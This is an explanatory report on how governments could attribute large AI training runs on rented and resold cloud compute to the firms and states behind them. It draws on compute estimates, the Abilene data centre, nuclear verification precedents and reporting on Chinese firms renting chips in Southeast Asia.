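# Attributing AI training runs to the firms and states behind them when computing power is rented and resold

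## What does it mean to attribute a training run, and who stands between the chip and the developer?

A training run is the computation that produces an artificial intelligence (AI) model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. For the largest models, thousands of specialised chips work together on a single run for weeks or months. Attributing a training run means linking it to the firm or state responsible for it, with a stated degree of confidence.

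Governments want that link because they cannot enforce their rules without knowing whom the rules apply to. The United States restricts who may obtain its most advanced AI chips, and the European Union places duties on firms that train models above a certain size. A developer (the organisation that decides on a run, directs it and keeps the resulting model) would usually be easy to identify if it trained on its own machines in its own building. Some developers do, but many others rent, and the firm they rent from may itself be renting the servers from someone else.

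### Chips, data centres and rented computing power

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) names three technical inputs to an AI system: data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". People can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, but compute needs hardware that draws a lot of electricity and comes from a handful of manufacturers. Sastry and colleagues therefore consider compute the input that governments can most readily detect, measure and withhold. Training uses more compute than any other part of a model's development. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters as the model processes a vast body of data, much of it from the internet. Once the developer deploys the model, chips of the same kind run it for users, which is called inference.

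An AI chip is a processor that performs many simple multiplications and additions at once. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia, whose H100 has become a common yardstick for comparing data centres. In the arrangement described in *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), several chips sit in one computer, called a node. A network links the nodes into a cluster, and a data centre houses the cluster and supplies it with power, cooling and connections to the outside. The chips in a large run constantly exchange intermediate results, so developers normally keep them in one place.

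Developers rent mainly because such a facility costs a great deal before it earns anything. The customer never receives a chip. Its engineers log in over a network, from wherever they are. Export lawyers call this remote access, while the industry calls the service cloud computing or, more exactly, infrastructure as a service. Any firm that sells such access is a compute provider. Compute providers range from hyperscalers, which are giants such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, to neoclouds, whose main business is renting out AI chips.

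A government can keep track of chips more easily if firms rent them out instead of selling them. Heim and Egan (2023) compared the two in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the United States Department of Commerce. A firm that has exported a chip has no direct control over who uses it next, or for what. A firm that rents the chip out can cut off access at any time, and it already measures each customer's use for billing. The comparison holds only if the provider knows who its customer is, and that condition fails when a customer rents the same chips on to a third party. Heim and Egan noted that the United States government was already planning rules to make foreign resellers of American cloud services identify their customers.

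### How much computing a run takes

Engineers measure the compute of a run as the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations). Anyone who knows four things about the hardware can work it out:

*Compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds*

Take 32,000 H100 chips that run for 90 days. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, an entry in a research group's directory of large data centres, implies a peak of about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. No real run reaches the peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. If they achieve 20 per cent of it, each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds. The product is:

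32,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × 7,776,000 ≈ 10²⁶ FLOP

These figures are realistic. Meta reported 3.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on each of 32,000 GPUs when it trained its Llama 4 Behemoth model. In an example from the European Commission's guidelines, reproduced by PPC Land, 370,000 hours on a single H100 amount to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The share of the peak is easy to get wrong because an H100's peak in 16-bit arithmetic is half its 8-bit peak. The same useful speed can therefore count as 20 or 40 per cent, and an analyst who mixes up the two formats misjudges the run by a factor of two.

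The result matters because legal duties begin at particular amounts of compute. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP is a general-purpose model, and that one trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries systemic risk. The provider of a model above the higher threshold must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks. The cluster in the example would pass the lower threshold in a little over two hours and the higher one in nine days.

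Training compute can also be estimated without knowing anything about the hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, sets the hardware-based estimate beside one that starts from the model's parameters. Another of the Commission's examples, also in PPC Land, illustrates the second method. A model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens (fragments of words), took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, or six operations per parameter per token.

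These two methods use figures held by different parties. The compute provider has the number of chips and the hours in its accounts, and the developer knows the number of parameters and tokens. None of these four figures identifies a person or a firm. An investigator who obtained both sets could check whether a given cluster could have trained a given model, though a match would be weak evidence by itself, since many runs are of similar size. Heim and colleagues point out that a customer's total use sets only an upper limit for any one job, because the customer may have used it for a single large model, several small ones or inference.

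### Three questions in one

In computer security, attribution can mean tracing an intrusion to a machine, to the person who launched it, or to the party ultimately responsible. Herbert Lin separates these meanings in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016) and illustrates them with an invented case. Someone breaks into a Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas whose owner, Karen, has no part in the attack. George, a Chinese citizen, controls her machine from Greece. He belongs to a Russian crime group whose head recently had dinner with a friend in the Russian security service, who complained about the San Francisco facility. The intrusion could be attributed to Karen's computer, to George or to the Russian state, and Lin argues that the right answer depends on what the person asking wants to do about it.

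A training run divides in much the same way.

- Which chips did the work? The answer is a set of machines at an address. An official who wants to stop a run in progress needs this before anything else, because somebody has to switch off the right servers.
- Which organisation directed it? That means the developer, whose staff chose the data, started the job and kept the model. An intelligence analyst who wants to know which company or army will soon have a new capability cares mostly about this.
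- Which firm or state answers for it in law? A regulator who wants to impose a fine, or a government that wants to lodge a protest, needs a legal person or a state, and the rules that point to one may look to the provider, to the signatory of a contract or to the company at the top of a corporate group.

Investigators can answer one of these questions soundly without being able to answer the others. They may be certain that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP took place in a particular hall of a particular building, but not know whose model it produced. Sometimes a company publishes a model, so the developer is known, but there are only rumours about where the chips are.

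Attributing a training run differs from attributing a hack in two ways. First, Lin's investigators start from damage, such as a missing file or a malfunctioning machine, and he warns that without such a clue there will normally be no investigation. A training run does no damage while it is under way, so investigators need some other reason to look. Second, Karen was an unwitting link who kept no records of George, while the intermediaries in a training run are businesses that want to be paid and have contracts, invoices and meters. This leaves more evidence than most intrusions do, but it is spread across several firms, and Lin's point about Karen's computer applies to each of them. Investigators can access a private party's records only as far as local law allows, and the records may be gone by the time they ask.

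### A chain from chip to developer

The following chain is invented, but each link is an ordinary kind of business. The run uses 32,000 H100 chips for 90 days, as in the formula.

An American chip maker sells the chips, built into servers, to a financing company, which owns them as an investment and leases them to a neocloud. The neocloud puts the servers in a data centre in State A, the host state, and a separate building operator owns the data centre. The neocloud rents all 32,000 chips to a reseller, a firm registered in State B that rents computing power from one party and rents it on to another. The reseller signs a contract with a small company, also registered in State B. That company is the customer of record, meaning the customer named in the contract, and is a subsidiary of a large technology group with headquarters in State C. The group is the developer, and its engineers log in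 from State D, where it has a research office.

The run can become hard to attribute even if no one in the chain lies. The table shows what each party would normally know. The neocloud's row is based on Heim and colleagues' survey of what compute providers collect, and the other rows follow from each party's role in the example.

| Party | Normally knows | Lost to it at the next handover |
|---|---|---|
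| Chip maker | Chip serial numbers; the first buyer | Where the chips go later, who uses them and for what |
| Financing company | Serial numbers of its servers; the neocloud's lease payments | All use of the chips |
| Building operator | Power use; who leases the halls; who enters | The neocloud's customers; type of workload |
| Neocloud | Serial numbers; chip-hours; power use; the reseller's payments; login addresses; signs of the type of workload | The reseller's customer; the origin of logins, if these pass through the reseller's own gateway |
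| Reseller | The subsidiary's name, payments and stated purpose; user accounts and their login addresses | The owner behind the subsidiary, unless the reseller asks |
| Subsidiary (customer of record) | The contract; the price; its own parent | Often the technical content of the run |
| Parent company (developer) | Purpose and budget; type of workload; the finished model | Serial numbers; who owns the chips and the building |
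| Engineers | Code, data and progress of the run; the model itself | The contracts and owners between them and the chips |

The parties near the hardware know how much computing took place and where, while those near the model know what it was for. These two kinds of information can be connected, if at all, in the middle of the chain, which is where a resale takes place. Before the reseller entered, the neocloud could have linked 69 million chip-hours in State A to the name of the company that used them, but now it can link them only to the reseller. The reseller knows its customer's name but has no power meter, and that customer is a subsidiary. To trace the subsidiary to the group in State C, the reseller would have to find out who owns it. This is one aim of know-your-customer (KYC) checks, the steps a seller takes to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the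 product.

A reseller also makes it harder to tell how much computing power each run used. Suppose it had rented 48,000 chips from the neocloud for the same 90 days and divided them among three customers. The neocloud's invoices would be consistent with a single run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP under the reseller's name, when three unrelated firms had each done a smaller run. Even an honest report to a regulator would overstate the size of the largest run and omit all three developers.

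Resale is especially harmful to attribution because the evidence of a customer's identity was already the weakest. Heim and colleagues looked at how easily a customer could falsify each kind of record. Hours of use and hardware configuration come from the provider's own systems, and the customer can hardly alter them. A customer can disguise patterns of power use and network traffic, but doing so probably slows the run down. Names, billing addresses and login addresses come from the customer, who can fake much of this information. Providers typically cannot inspect code and data, by design, because customers insist on confidentiality. The evidence for the size of a run is therefore more reliable than the evidence for who is behind it, and every reseller adds another set of easily faked identity records.

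### Renting, reselling and rerouting

Public discussion of chips abroad often fails to distinguish between rental, resale and rerouting. In a rental, one party uses another's chips at a place both have agreed on. In a resale, a party that has rented chips rents them to someone else, so the user and the operator of the chips have no contract with each other. In rerouting, chips or jobs move to a place other than the declared one. For example, an owner might declare a server for State A and then ship it to State C, or a customer might book a training job in State A that the reseller quietly runs on a cluster in another country.

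A simple rental leaves a complete record of the user, the operator and the address, although it is split between two firms. Resale removes the user's name from the operator's books but leaves the address correct. Rerouting leaves a false address, though the names and payments may all be genuine. An investigator who suspects resale should therefore follow contracts and ownership, while one who suspects rerouting has to check physical facts, such as whether the servers are still where the paperwork puts them.

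The difference is also legal. In November 2025, *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, a Financial Times report republished in The Irish Times, described how Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models in data centres across Southeast Asia. Chinese companies there typically leased facilities that non-Chinese firms owned and operated. The report relied on unnamed sources, and the Singapore operator who vouched for the legality of the business was making money from it. But the legal judgement had firmer support, because the Trump administration had scrapped a rule from the previous administration that was meant to close off this route. On that account, the practice was lawful cross-border rental at the time. To show a breach, someone would have needed more than evidence that a Chinese developer was using Nvidia chips in Malaysia, for instance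 evidence that the chips had gone on to China.

### An ordinary chain in Texas

Long chains also occur outside China, and they do not suggest that anybody has something to hide. OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, has stated publicly in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it trained GPT-5.5 at a site in Abilene, Texas, which runs on Oracle's cloud service and uses Nvidia's GB200 systems. The site is the flagship of Stargate, OpenAI's programme for building computing capacity.

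Several contracts separate OpenAI from the owner of the land under those chips. Lancium owns the land, Data Center Dynamics reported. A $15 billion joint venture pays for the buildings. Crusoe (2025), which develops the campus, named its partners in the venture as funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure, an advisory and investment firm. JPMorgan Chase arranged the construction loans. Crusoe also operates the facility, while Oracle leases it for 15 years and supplies the hardware, according to The Decoder. According to a press report quoted by the commentator Siegler, Oracle is buying about 400,000 GB200 chips and leasing the computing power to OpenAI. Epoch AI likewise lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user.

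Unlike the invented chain, this one has no reseller or obscure subsidiary, and Oracle serves as both the financing company and the neocloud. It still has a landowner, a group of investors, a lender, a building operator and a cloud company between the land and the developer. Some of the paperwork discloses as little as any in the example. Crusoe's announcement mentions neither Oracle nor OpenAI. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025), a notice from the lawyers on the deal, identifies the tenant of the whole campus only as a "Fortune 100 hyperscaler tenant". As late as September 2026, according to Epoch AI, an Oracle executive told investors that six of the eight buildings had gone to "the customer". Leaving a tenant's name out of a press release is routine in commercial property, though a reader who knew only these three statements might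 suspect concealment. OpenAI had been advertising the site all along, and when it announced further Stargate sites, it had already said publicly that Oracle was delivering racks to Abilene and that training there had begun.

Abilene also shows how much outsiders can learn without the developer's help. Epoch AI dates the buildings from satellite and drone images, regulatory filings and company statements. It counts two of them as operational at the end of April 2026, when OpenAI made its statement about GPT-5.5, with computing power equal to about 255,000 H100s. At the efficiency assumed in the formula, that much hardware could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over eleven days. By November 2026 Epoch AI's estimate for all eight buildings had reached about 1,019,000 H100-equivalents. From these figures an analyst can work out what could have been run at the site, but not the size of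 the GPT-5.5 run, because OpenAI was also using Abilene for inference. The link between the site and GPT-5.5 also depends on OpenAI's statement. There is little reason to doubt that statement, since OpenAI gains nothing by naming the wrong site and its account agrees with what the other firms have published, but a developer with something to lose would not be so forthcoming.

The name of the campus is also becoming less useful for identifying who ran a job there. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft was taking over a construction project that OpenAI had declined to pursue, which will make the two companies neighbours in one of the country's largest AI complexes. Crusoe is building for both. Once the new buildings are running, an investigator who has traced a job to "Crusoe, Abilene" will still have to find out which company's buildings it ran in.

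## Why do missile fields identify their operators when data centres do not?

States have monitored each other's nuclear forces for more than fifty years, and several proposals for monitoring AI are modelled on that experience. Much of that monitoring relies on inferring who operates a weapon from where it is. An analyst who finds a missile silo in a satellite image of North Dakota concludes that the United States has a nuclear missile there. The analyst does not need to ask whether the silo's owner has rented it to someone else, or whether a customer abroad is using it over a network.

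The inference works because four things are true of a silo:

- It is large and stays in one place, so satellites can find it and analysts can count it. A missile submarine moves, but there are few of them and they return to known ports.
- It has no civil use.
- It stands on its owner's territory, as a submarine sails under its owner's flag.
- The armed forces of the state run it.

Under these conditions, finding a missile field also identifies the party responsible for it. A large data centre is usually easy to find too, but a private company normally runs it, and its customers may be civilian and may be in another country.

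### How states watch missiles, uranium and nuclear tests

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews three families of nuclear agreements. The basic tools for verifying them are national technical means, which are satellites, radar and other instruments that a state uses to check another's compliance from a distance. The SALT I agreements, the earliest American–Soviet limits on nuclear missiles, authorised no other means of verification because the Soviet side feared that inspectors would spy.

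Later treaties also required each side to give the other a list of its missiles and bombers with their locations. Inspectors visited the listed bases between 10 and 28 times a year, depending on the treaty, mostly to count and measure. Baker points out that a detailed list helps even when it is false. If Russia declared only a national total, the Americans would need to know about many bases to disprove it, but a single visit can expose a false figure for one base.

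The treaties also made the weapons easier to recognise. The parties agreed not to cover mobile missiles with nets, to keep certain equipment in certain places, to give missile types distinguishing features and, in some cases, to open roofs so that satellites could photograph the inside.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, each state without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material and the plants that hold it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check these accounts with scales, radiation detectors, seals and cameras. Private companies own many of the plants, but the state must make them keep accounts, and the state itself reports to the agency.

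A network of about 300 sensor stations detects nuclear explosions by picking up waves in the ground, sea and air, as well as radioactive particles. Analysts locate an explosion from the waves, much as seismologists locate an earthquake, or trace the particles to their source by running a model of the world's winds backwards. According to Baker, the network detected all six of North Korea's known tests. These methods give the time and place of an explosion, and analysts identify the state from the location.

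Few of the American–Russian arrangements are still in operation. The United States withdrew from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles after accusing Russia of testing a banned missile. New START, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, expired on 5 February 2026 (CBS News, *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires*). Russia had already halted inspections and data exchanges in 2023. Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists told Fox News that states now have only national technical means for monitoring each other's forces (*World enters uncharted era as US-Russia nuclear treaty expires*, 2026). The American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 but promised only further dialogue (Kang, *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*). When Baker wrote, the sensor network was working, although the test-ban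 treaty that established it had not entered into force.

The loss of inspections makes warhead counts less certain but does not affect attribution, because a silo in Siberia belongs to Russia whether or not a treaty is in force.

### What changes when the object is a data centre

Baker considers only AI training on large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors would verify through mechanisms on the chips themselves. If engineers can make these checks secure and affordable, and governments set up a limited system early, he expects the remaining difficulties to be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators overcame. But he is asking whether a state is complying with an agreement. Rented computing power has no equivalent of the nonproliferation system he describes, in which the state has to account for the nuclear material in all its plants, including private ones, so inspectors seldom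 need to work out which company was behind an activity.

Baker counts the civil uses of data centres as a similarity with the nuclear case, but the similarity is with the civil nuclear industry, not with missile fields. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can be rearranged to enrich it for a bomb. The IAEA can still police enrichment plants because uranium is rare and radioactive and leaves traces. Inspectors wipe a surface with a cloth and send it to a laboratory. They found processed uranium this way at three undeclared sites in Iran, and the government struggled to explain it. Baker sees no obvious counterpart for AI, and training a model leaves no particles for inspectors to collect.

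The force that owns a missile silo also guards it, maintains it and would fire the missile. At the Abilene data centre, private ownership splits the equivalent roles among several companies, so an observer can correctly identify one company without identifying the AI developer.

The location of nuclear weapons can also mislead observers about who owns them. Baker notes that nuclear powers have stored weapons in countries that have none of their own. A host country that knows which foreign forces it is hosting can at least see their soldiers at the site. A foreign tenant of a data centre may send nobody, leaving only employees of the building operator or the cloud company on site.

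The hardest difference to overcome is that a missile is an object, while training is an activity. If a treaty limits missiles, any missile above the limit is itself a violation. A hall full of AI chips is lawful almost everywhere, and it looks the same from outside whether the chips are training a model or running one for users. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) build on Baker's work and distinguish detecting unauthorised data centres from detecting unauthorised training runs. They think even inspectors inside the building would probably need chips with activity logs to detect a forbidden run.

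*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, while AI has no equivalent way of detecting harmful outcomes in advance. This is a fair objection to verifying how a model will behave, but it is too strong for attribution, because analysts can measure a data centre's power supply, cooling equipment and floor space, and other analysts can check their results. However, these measurements describe the building, which may bear no physical trace of the tenant.

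### What images, permits and power data reveal

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory: large cooling units on the roof or beside the walls, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. When a newspaper reported that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI searched satellite images of the county until it found freshly cleared land and suitable buildings. It confirmed the find by comparing the buildings with an Amazon data centre it had already identified in Indiana.

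A data centre whose architectural style reveals its owner is the closest equivalent to a missile silo. But the style identifies only the cloud company, which may not be the one training the model. Amazon, for example, rents computing power to others, including the AI developer Anthropic.

The cooling equipment also shows roughly how much power the chips can use, since nearly all the electricity they draw turns into heat. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed almost exactly the same capacity, in gallons of water per minute. Epoch AI believes that four in five of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Some errors have been larger. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook one type of cooling equipment for another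 and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Standard Amazon buildings are also difficult because they can house tens of thousands of chips without any obvious fans outside.

Images can show whether equipment is running. In December 2025, snow lay in the fan openings of some chillers at an Alibaba site in Zhangbei, in northern China. Warm air from running chillers would have melted the snow, so Epoch AI's researchers concluded that those chillers were probably off. This comes from a copy of the data that Globaia (2026) published in September.

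Permits provide information that images cannot. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so an American operator normally needs an air quality permit, and the application often includes blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the name of the facility's owner. Many other countries publish less. Epoch AI's database is still mostly American, and its researchers estimate that it covers 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 79 per cent. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, notes that Epoch AI has published its method without explaining in detail how to analyse the images, so outsiders can check its calculations more easily than its interpretation of the images.

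The database also lists the owner of the chips and the AI laboratories that use them. Epoch AI labels each name "confident", "likely" or "speculative". Of 96 sites, 86 have a named chip owner and 71 a named user. Of the 248 dated records of chips across the sites, 88 per cent name an owner but only 65 per cent name a user. All these figures include speculative names. The following entries come from the copy that Globaia published.

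| Site | Chip owner | User |
|---|---|---|
| xAI QTS Atlanta, United States | SpaceXAI (confident) | SpaceXAI (confident) |
| Alibaba Zhangbei, China | Alibaba (confident) | Alibaba (likely) |
| Microsoft-Nebius New Jersey, United States | Nebius (confident) | Microsoft (likely) |
| CoreWeave Norway | CoreWeave (confident) | OpenAI (speculative) |
| Microsoft SAT14, Texas | Microsoft (confident) | None given |
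| Southgate Melbourne, Australia | Firmus (confident) | None given |

These six sites are a small sample and were not chosen to be representative. The owner is certain in every row, but the user is less certain when a cloud company owns the chips. When Epoch AI is sure of the user, the evidence usually comes from documents. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, occupies only part of its building in Atlanta, so the cooling equipment cannot be used to work out its share of the load. Its chip count became public when a news outlet reported on papers submitted to a county development authority. Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a site may not establish who uses it and how much of it they use, because rental arrangements are often secret.

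An analyst who recognises a missile silo learns who owns it, but Epoch AI's researchers often need to know who owns a data centre before they can say what is in it. They usually have no details of the hardware, so they infer the type of chip from the owner's recent purchases. For example, they assume that a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia B200s. If they had the wrong owner, they could also get the computing capacity wrong.

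The fifth-largest site by power in Epoch AI's data is DayOne Nusajaya in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, with 473 megawatts. In one summary, Epoch AI names the chip owner of each of the four larger sites but not of this one. The omission isn't evidence of anything improper, but a government concerned about Chinese access would want this name more than most, because the Financial Times has reported that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their models in the region.

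Power data do not identify the operator either. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a government could estimate a data centre's computing from the energy it receives, but they expect such coarse estimates to catch only large violations. A run on 32,000 H100s, as in the invented chain, would use about 3 per cent of Abilene's estimated capacity in November 2026. According to Epoch AI, data centres' average power draw is typically between 60 and 80 per cent of capacity, so a single run of that size could easily go unnoticed amid ordinary variation. Even if the run filled a whole building, the meter reading would be the same whichever tenant was responsible.

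### Nuclear cases in which attribution was hard

It would be wrong to conclude that nuclear attribution is always easy. Three well-known cases each lacked something that the missile field provides.

On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite, built to watch for nuclear tests, recorded a double flash over the ocean far south of Africa, of the kind that atmospheric nuclear explosions produce. Many suspected Israel, South Africa or both, while a panel of scientists convened by the White House thought the flash had probably not come from a nuclear explosion. Baker still describes the evidence as mixed. He adds that a much stronger network of sensors would monitor a test today. That would help to settle whether there had been an explosion. The location of a test usually identifies the state behind it, but the high seas are nobody's territory, so even a more accurate position would not identify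 who was responsible.

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Al Kibar, in eastern Syria. The land was clearly Syria's, but what the building had been was disputed. The IAEA did not conclude until 2011 that it had "very likely" been an undeclared nuclear reactor. Part of the evidence was commercial. Between 2002 and 2006 the Syrian atomic energy authority had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that can shield against radiation. Syria told the agency that the barite was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents said it was for acid filtration. After the bombing, the authority asked the supplier to stop deliveries. American officials also said that North Korea had helped to build the reactor, which nobody could have established from satellite images of the finished building.

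An AI data centre usually presents the opposite problem, because its cooling units make the building's function plain but the party using it is unknown. The method used in the barite case would still work on a reseller's contracts. Investigators there compared a buyer's statements with the paperwork.

The network of A. Q. Khan, the metallurgist who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, is the closest parallel. It sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In October 2003 officials in the Italian port of Taranto found thousands of centrifuge parts on the BBC China, a German-owned ship bound for Libya. A Malaysian engineering firm had made them to order for a trading company in Dubai, where one of Khan's associates also ran a computer business as a front. The Malaysian firm said it had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

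Finding the parts therefore identified a factory, and the factory's order book pointed to Dubai. Connecting these firms to Khan and his customers took insiders, intercepted shipments and cooperation between several governments. The Pakistani state's role was even harder to establish. In February 2004 Khan confessed on television and said he had acted without the government's authority. The president pardoned him, and Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him directly.

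The inspection system of the time was poorly suited to this kind of trade. Baker recounts that inspectors working under the standard agreements, which concentrated on plants that states had declared, missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. After the failure in Iraq, governments negotiated an additional agreement that gives the IAEA access to many more places, but Baker thinks the IAEA still needs tips from national intelligence agencies when it looks for hidden sites.

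### Rented computing power and the nuclear black market

A rented training run has more in common with A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network than with a missile field. In both cases, the goods have legitimate uses and pass through companies in several countries. An intermediary may not know who the final customer is, and a government that benefits can say that a private party acted alone. The evidence linking the supplier to the final customer is in orders, payments, company registers and employees' memories, most of which satellites cannot observe.

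The methods of procurement intelligence therefore suit such a chain. Baker lists human sources, intercepted shipments and the exchange of information between agencies. Wasil and colleagues propose close equivalents for AI: rewards and protection for whistleblowers, analysis of customs data, and bank reports on suspicious transactions. They also name shell companies as an obvious way to evade financial monitoring.

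Rental particularly weakens one of these methods, the use of customs records to find countries that import far more chips than their known data centres need. If a developer in State C rents chips in State A, the imports appear only in State A's records, where a neocloud can explain them by pointing to its real data centre. Khan's Libyan customers had to take delivery of their centrifuges, which gave the authorities a ship to search. A developer who rents chips receives the trained model as a file, so there is no comparable shipment to intercept.

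A training run is in some respects easier to investigate than a black market in centrifuge parts. A large run needs a conspicuous building with a great deal of power, whereas a workshop making centrifuge parts looks like any other workshop. Satellite analysis can therefore narrow the search to sites with enough capacity, which is the part of the missile-field method that still works. Renting computing power is also legal, and most of the intermediaries are lawful businesses that, unlike the front companies in Dubai, keep ordinary invoices and usage records.

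## What have investigators established in real cases?

Most public evidence about who trains on rented chips comes from South-East Asia. The United States does not let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's most advanced chips, but data centres in countries such as Malaysia rent them out. Journalists, think tanks and American officials have followed the contracts, company registers and shipments behind some of these arrangements. They have identified several customers and billions of dollars in payments, but they have not publicly traced a training run from particular chips to its developer in any of the cases below.

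### How much computing power Chinese firms rent abroad

Two people with direct knowledge were the source of the 2025 report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in the region. According to The Irish Times, they also said that offshore training had grown steadily since April 2025, when Washington restricted sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold only in China. But DeepSeek, which had built up a stock of Nvidia chips before the export bans, still trained in China. Chinese companies are also not allowed to take private data out of the country, so they have to customise models in China when they use a local client's data. An investigator who finds a Chinese company's lease in Malaysia therefore cannot assume that all its training happened there.

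On 30 September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Tencent, another Chinese technology group, had signed its own largest overseas lease, for about 100,000 advanced chips from Oracle over five years, at several data centres in South-East Asia. The deal was worth about $7 billion, with roughly 30 per cent due up front, according to The Straits Times' *China's Tencent leases 100,000 chips from US tech firm Oracle* (2026). That article came from Reuters, which could not verify the report. Neither company had disclosed the type of chip, the countries, the sites or the start date, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*, whose author tried to infer the type of chip from the price:

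$7 billion ÷ (100,000 chips × 5 years × 8,760 hours) ≈ $1.60 per chip-hour

That price is 43 per cent below the going rate for an H100 on a one-year contract, and newer chips cost more. It therefore fits the H100's generation best, but Tencent may have obtained a bulk discount on something better. Oracle cancelled the lease in early November, after American officials had expressed concern, according to *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. These reports at most connect a customer to a provider, and none identifies a model that Tencent trained on Oracle's chips.

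In 2025 Datasection, a Japanese data centre operator, disclosed the price of a contract for Nvidia's B200 chips but did not name the customer. That December the Financial Times reported that Tencent was renting chips of the same generation from Datasection in Japan and Australia. Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, puts Tencent's deal at $1.2 billion for 15,000 B200s and stresses that such rentals were legal at the time and not secret. It also reports that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries, though this does not show that they obtained it.

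The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has cited a figure of about 23 per cent for the share of China's AI chip access that will be remote by the end of 2026. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* repeats a projection by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that it takes from Nikkei Asia. The institute projects that remote access will make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. It is unclear whether the CNAS and institute figures have a common source. Both are quoted without a method, so readers can't tell what the totals include, for instance whether they count smuggled chips.

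ChinaTalk explains more of its reasoning. Its model of China's computing power puts the rented share at about a fifth in November 2026. Its April estimate was more than a third, but ChinaTalk has since changed the model, so the lower figure does not mean that Chinese firms are renting less. If only computing power suitable for training the most advanced models is counted, the rented share rises to a third, because rented chips tend to be in larger clusters than China's domestic ones. ChinaTalk estimates this rented capacity at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, enough for 37 simultaneous runs of the size in the invented chain. It asks readers to treat all these numbers as illustrative.

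*Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that reported remote access could increase China's computing power by at least 60 per cent in 2026. This increase is relative to what China would otherwise have. If rentals add 60 units to 100, they make up 37.5 per cent of the total, so the gap between this estimate and the 23 per cent CNAS cites is much smaller than it first appears, though still large.

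Analysts can start from the supply of chips or from the buildings that house them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* takes the first approach and puts worldwide sales of AI chips from 2022 to 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services leaves 16 million, and subtracting the capacity reserved for the leading American developers leaves about 9 million that anyone could rent. The most that Chinese customers could have rented from this stock is therefore more than seven times ChinaTalk's figure of 1.2 million, and only the providers' customer lists could lower that limit.

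ChinaTalk also started from the data centres, using Epoch AI's data on individual sites. Three sites in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94 per cent of the computing power at the overseas sites linked to Chinese tenants. One of them is DayOne Nusajaya, whose chip owner Epoch AI left out of its summary. DayOne gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a customer it describes only as a global technology company with a leading short-form video platform. ChinaTalk thinks this is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and few other candidates come to mind. This description is better evidence of the tenant's identity than satellite images could provide. But the revenue figure covers DayOne's whole business, so it does not prove that ByteDance uses any particular hall in Nusajaya.

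Licence applications identify the customer more directly, because the applicant has to give its name. According to documents disclosed by the House of Representatives on 19 November 2026, ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for 1.12 million H200 chips for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers American export controls, returned all the applications without acting on them. The applications are good evidence of who wanted the chips and how many, but the chips never arrived, so no training run can have used them.

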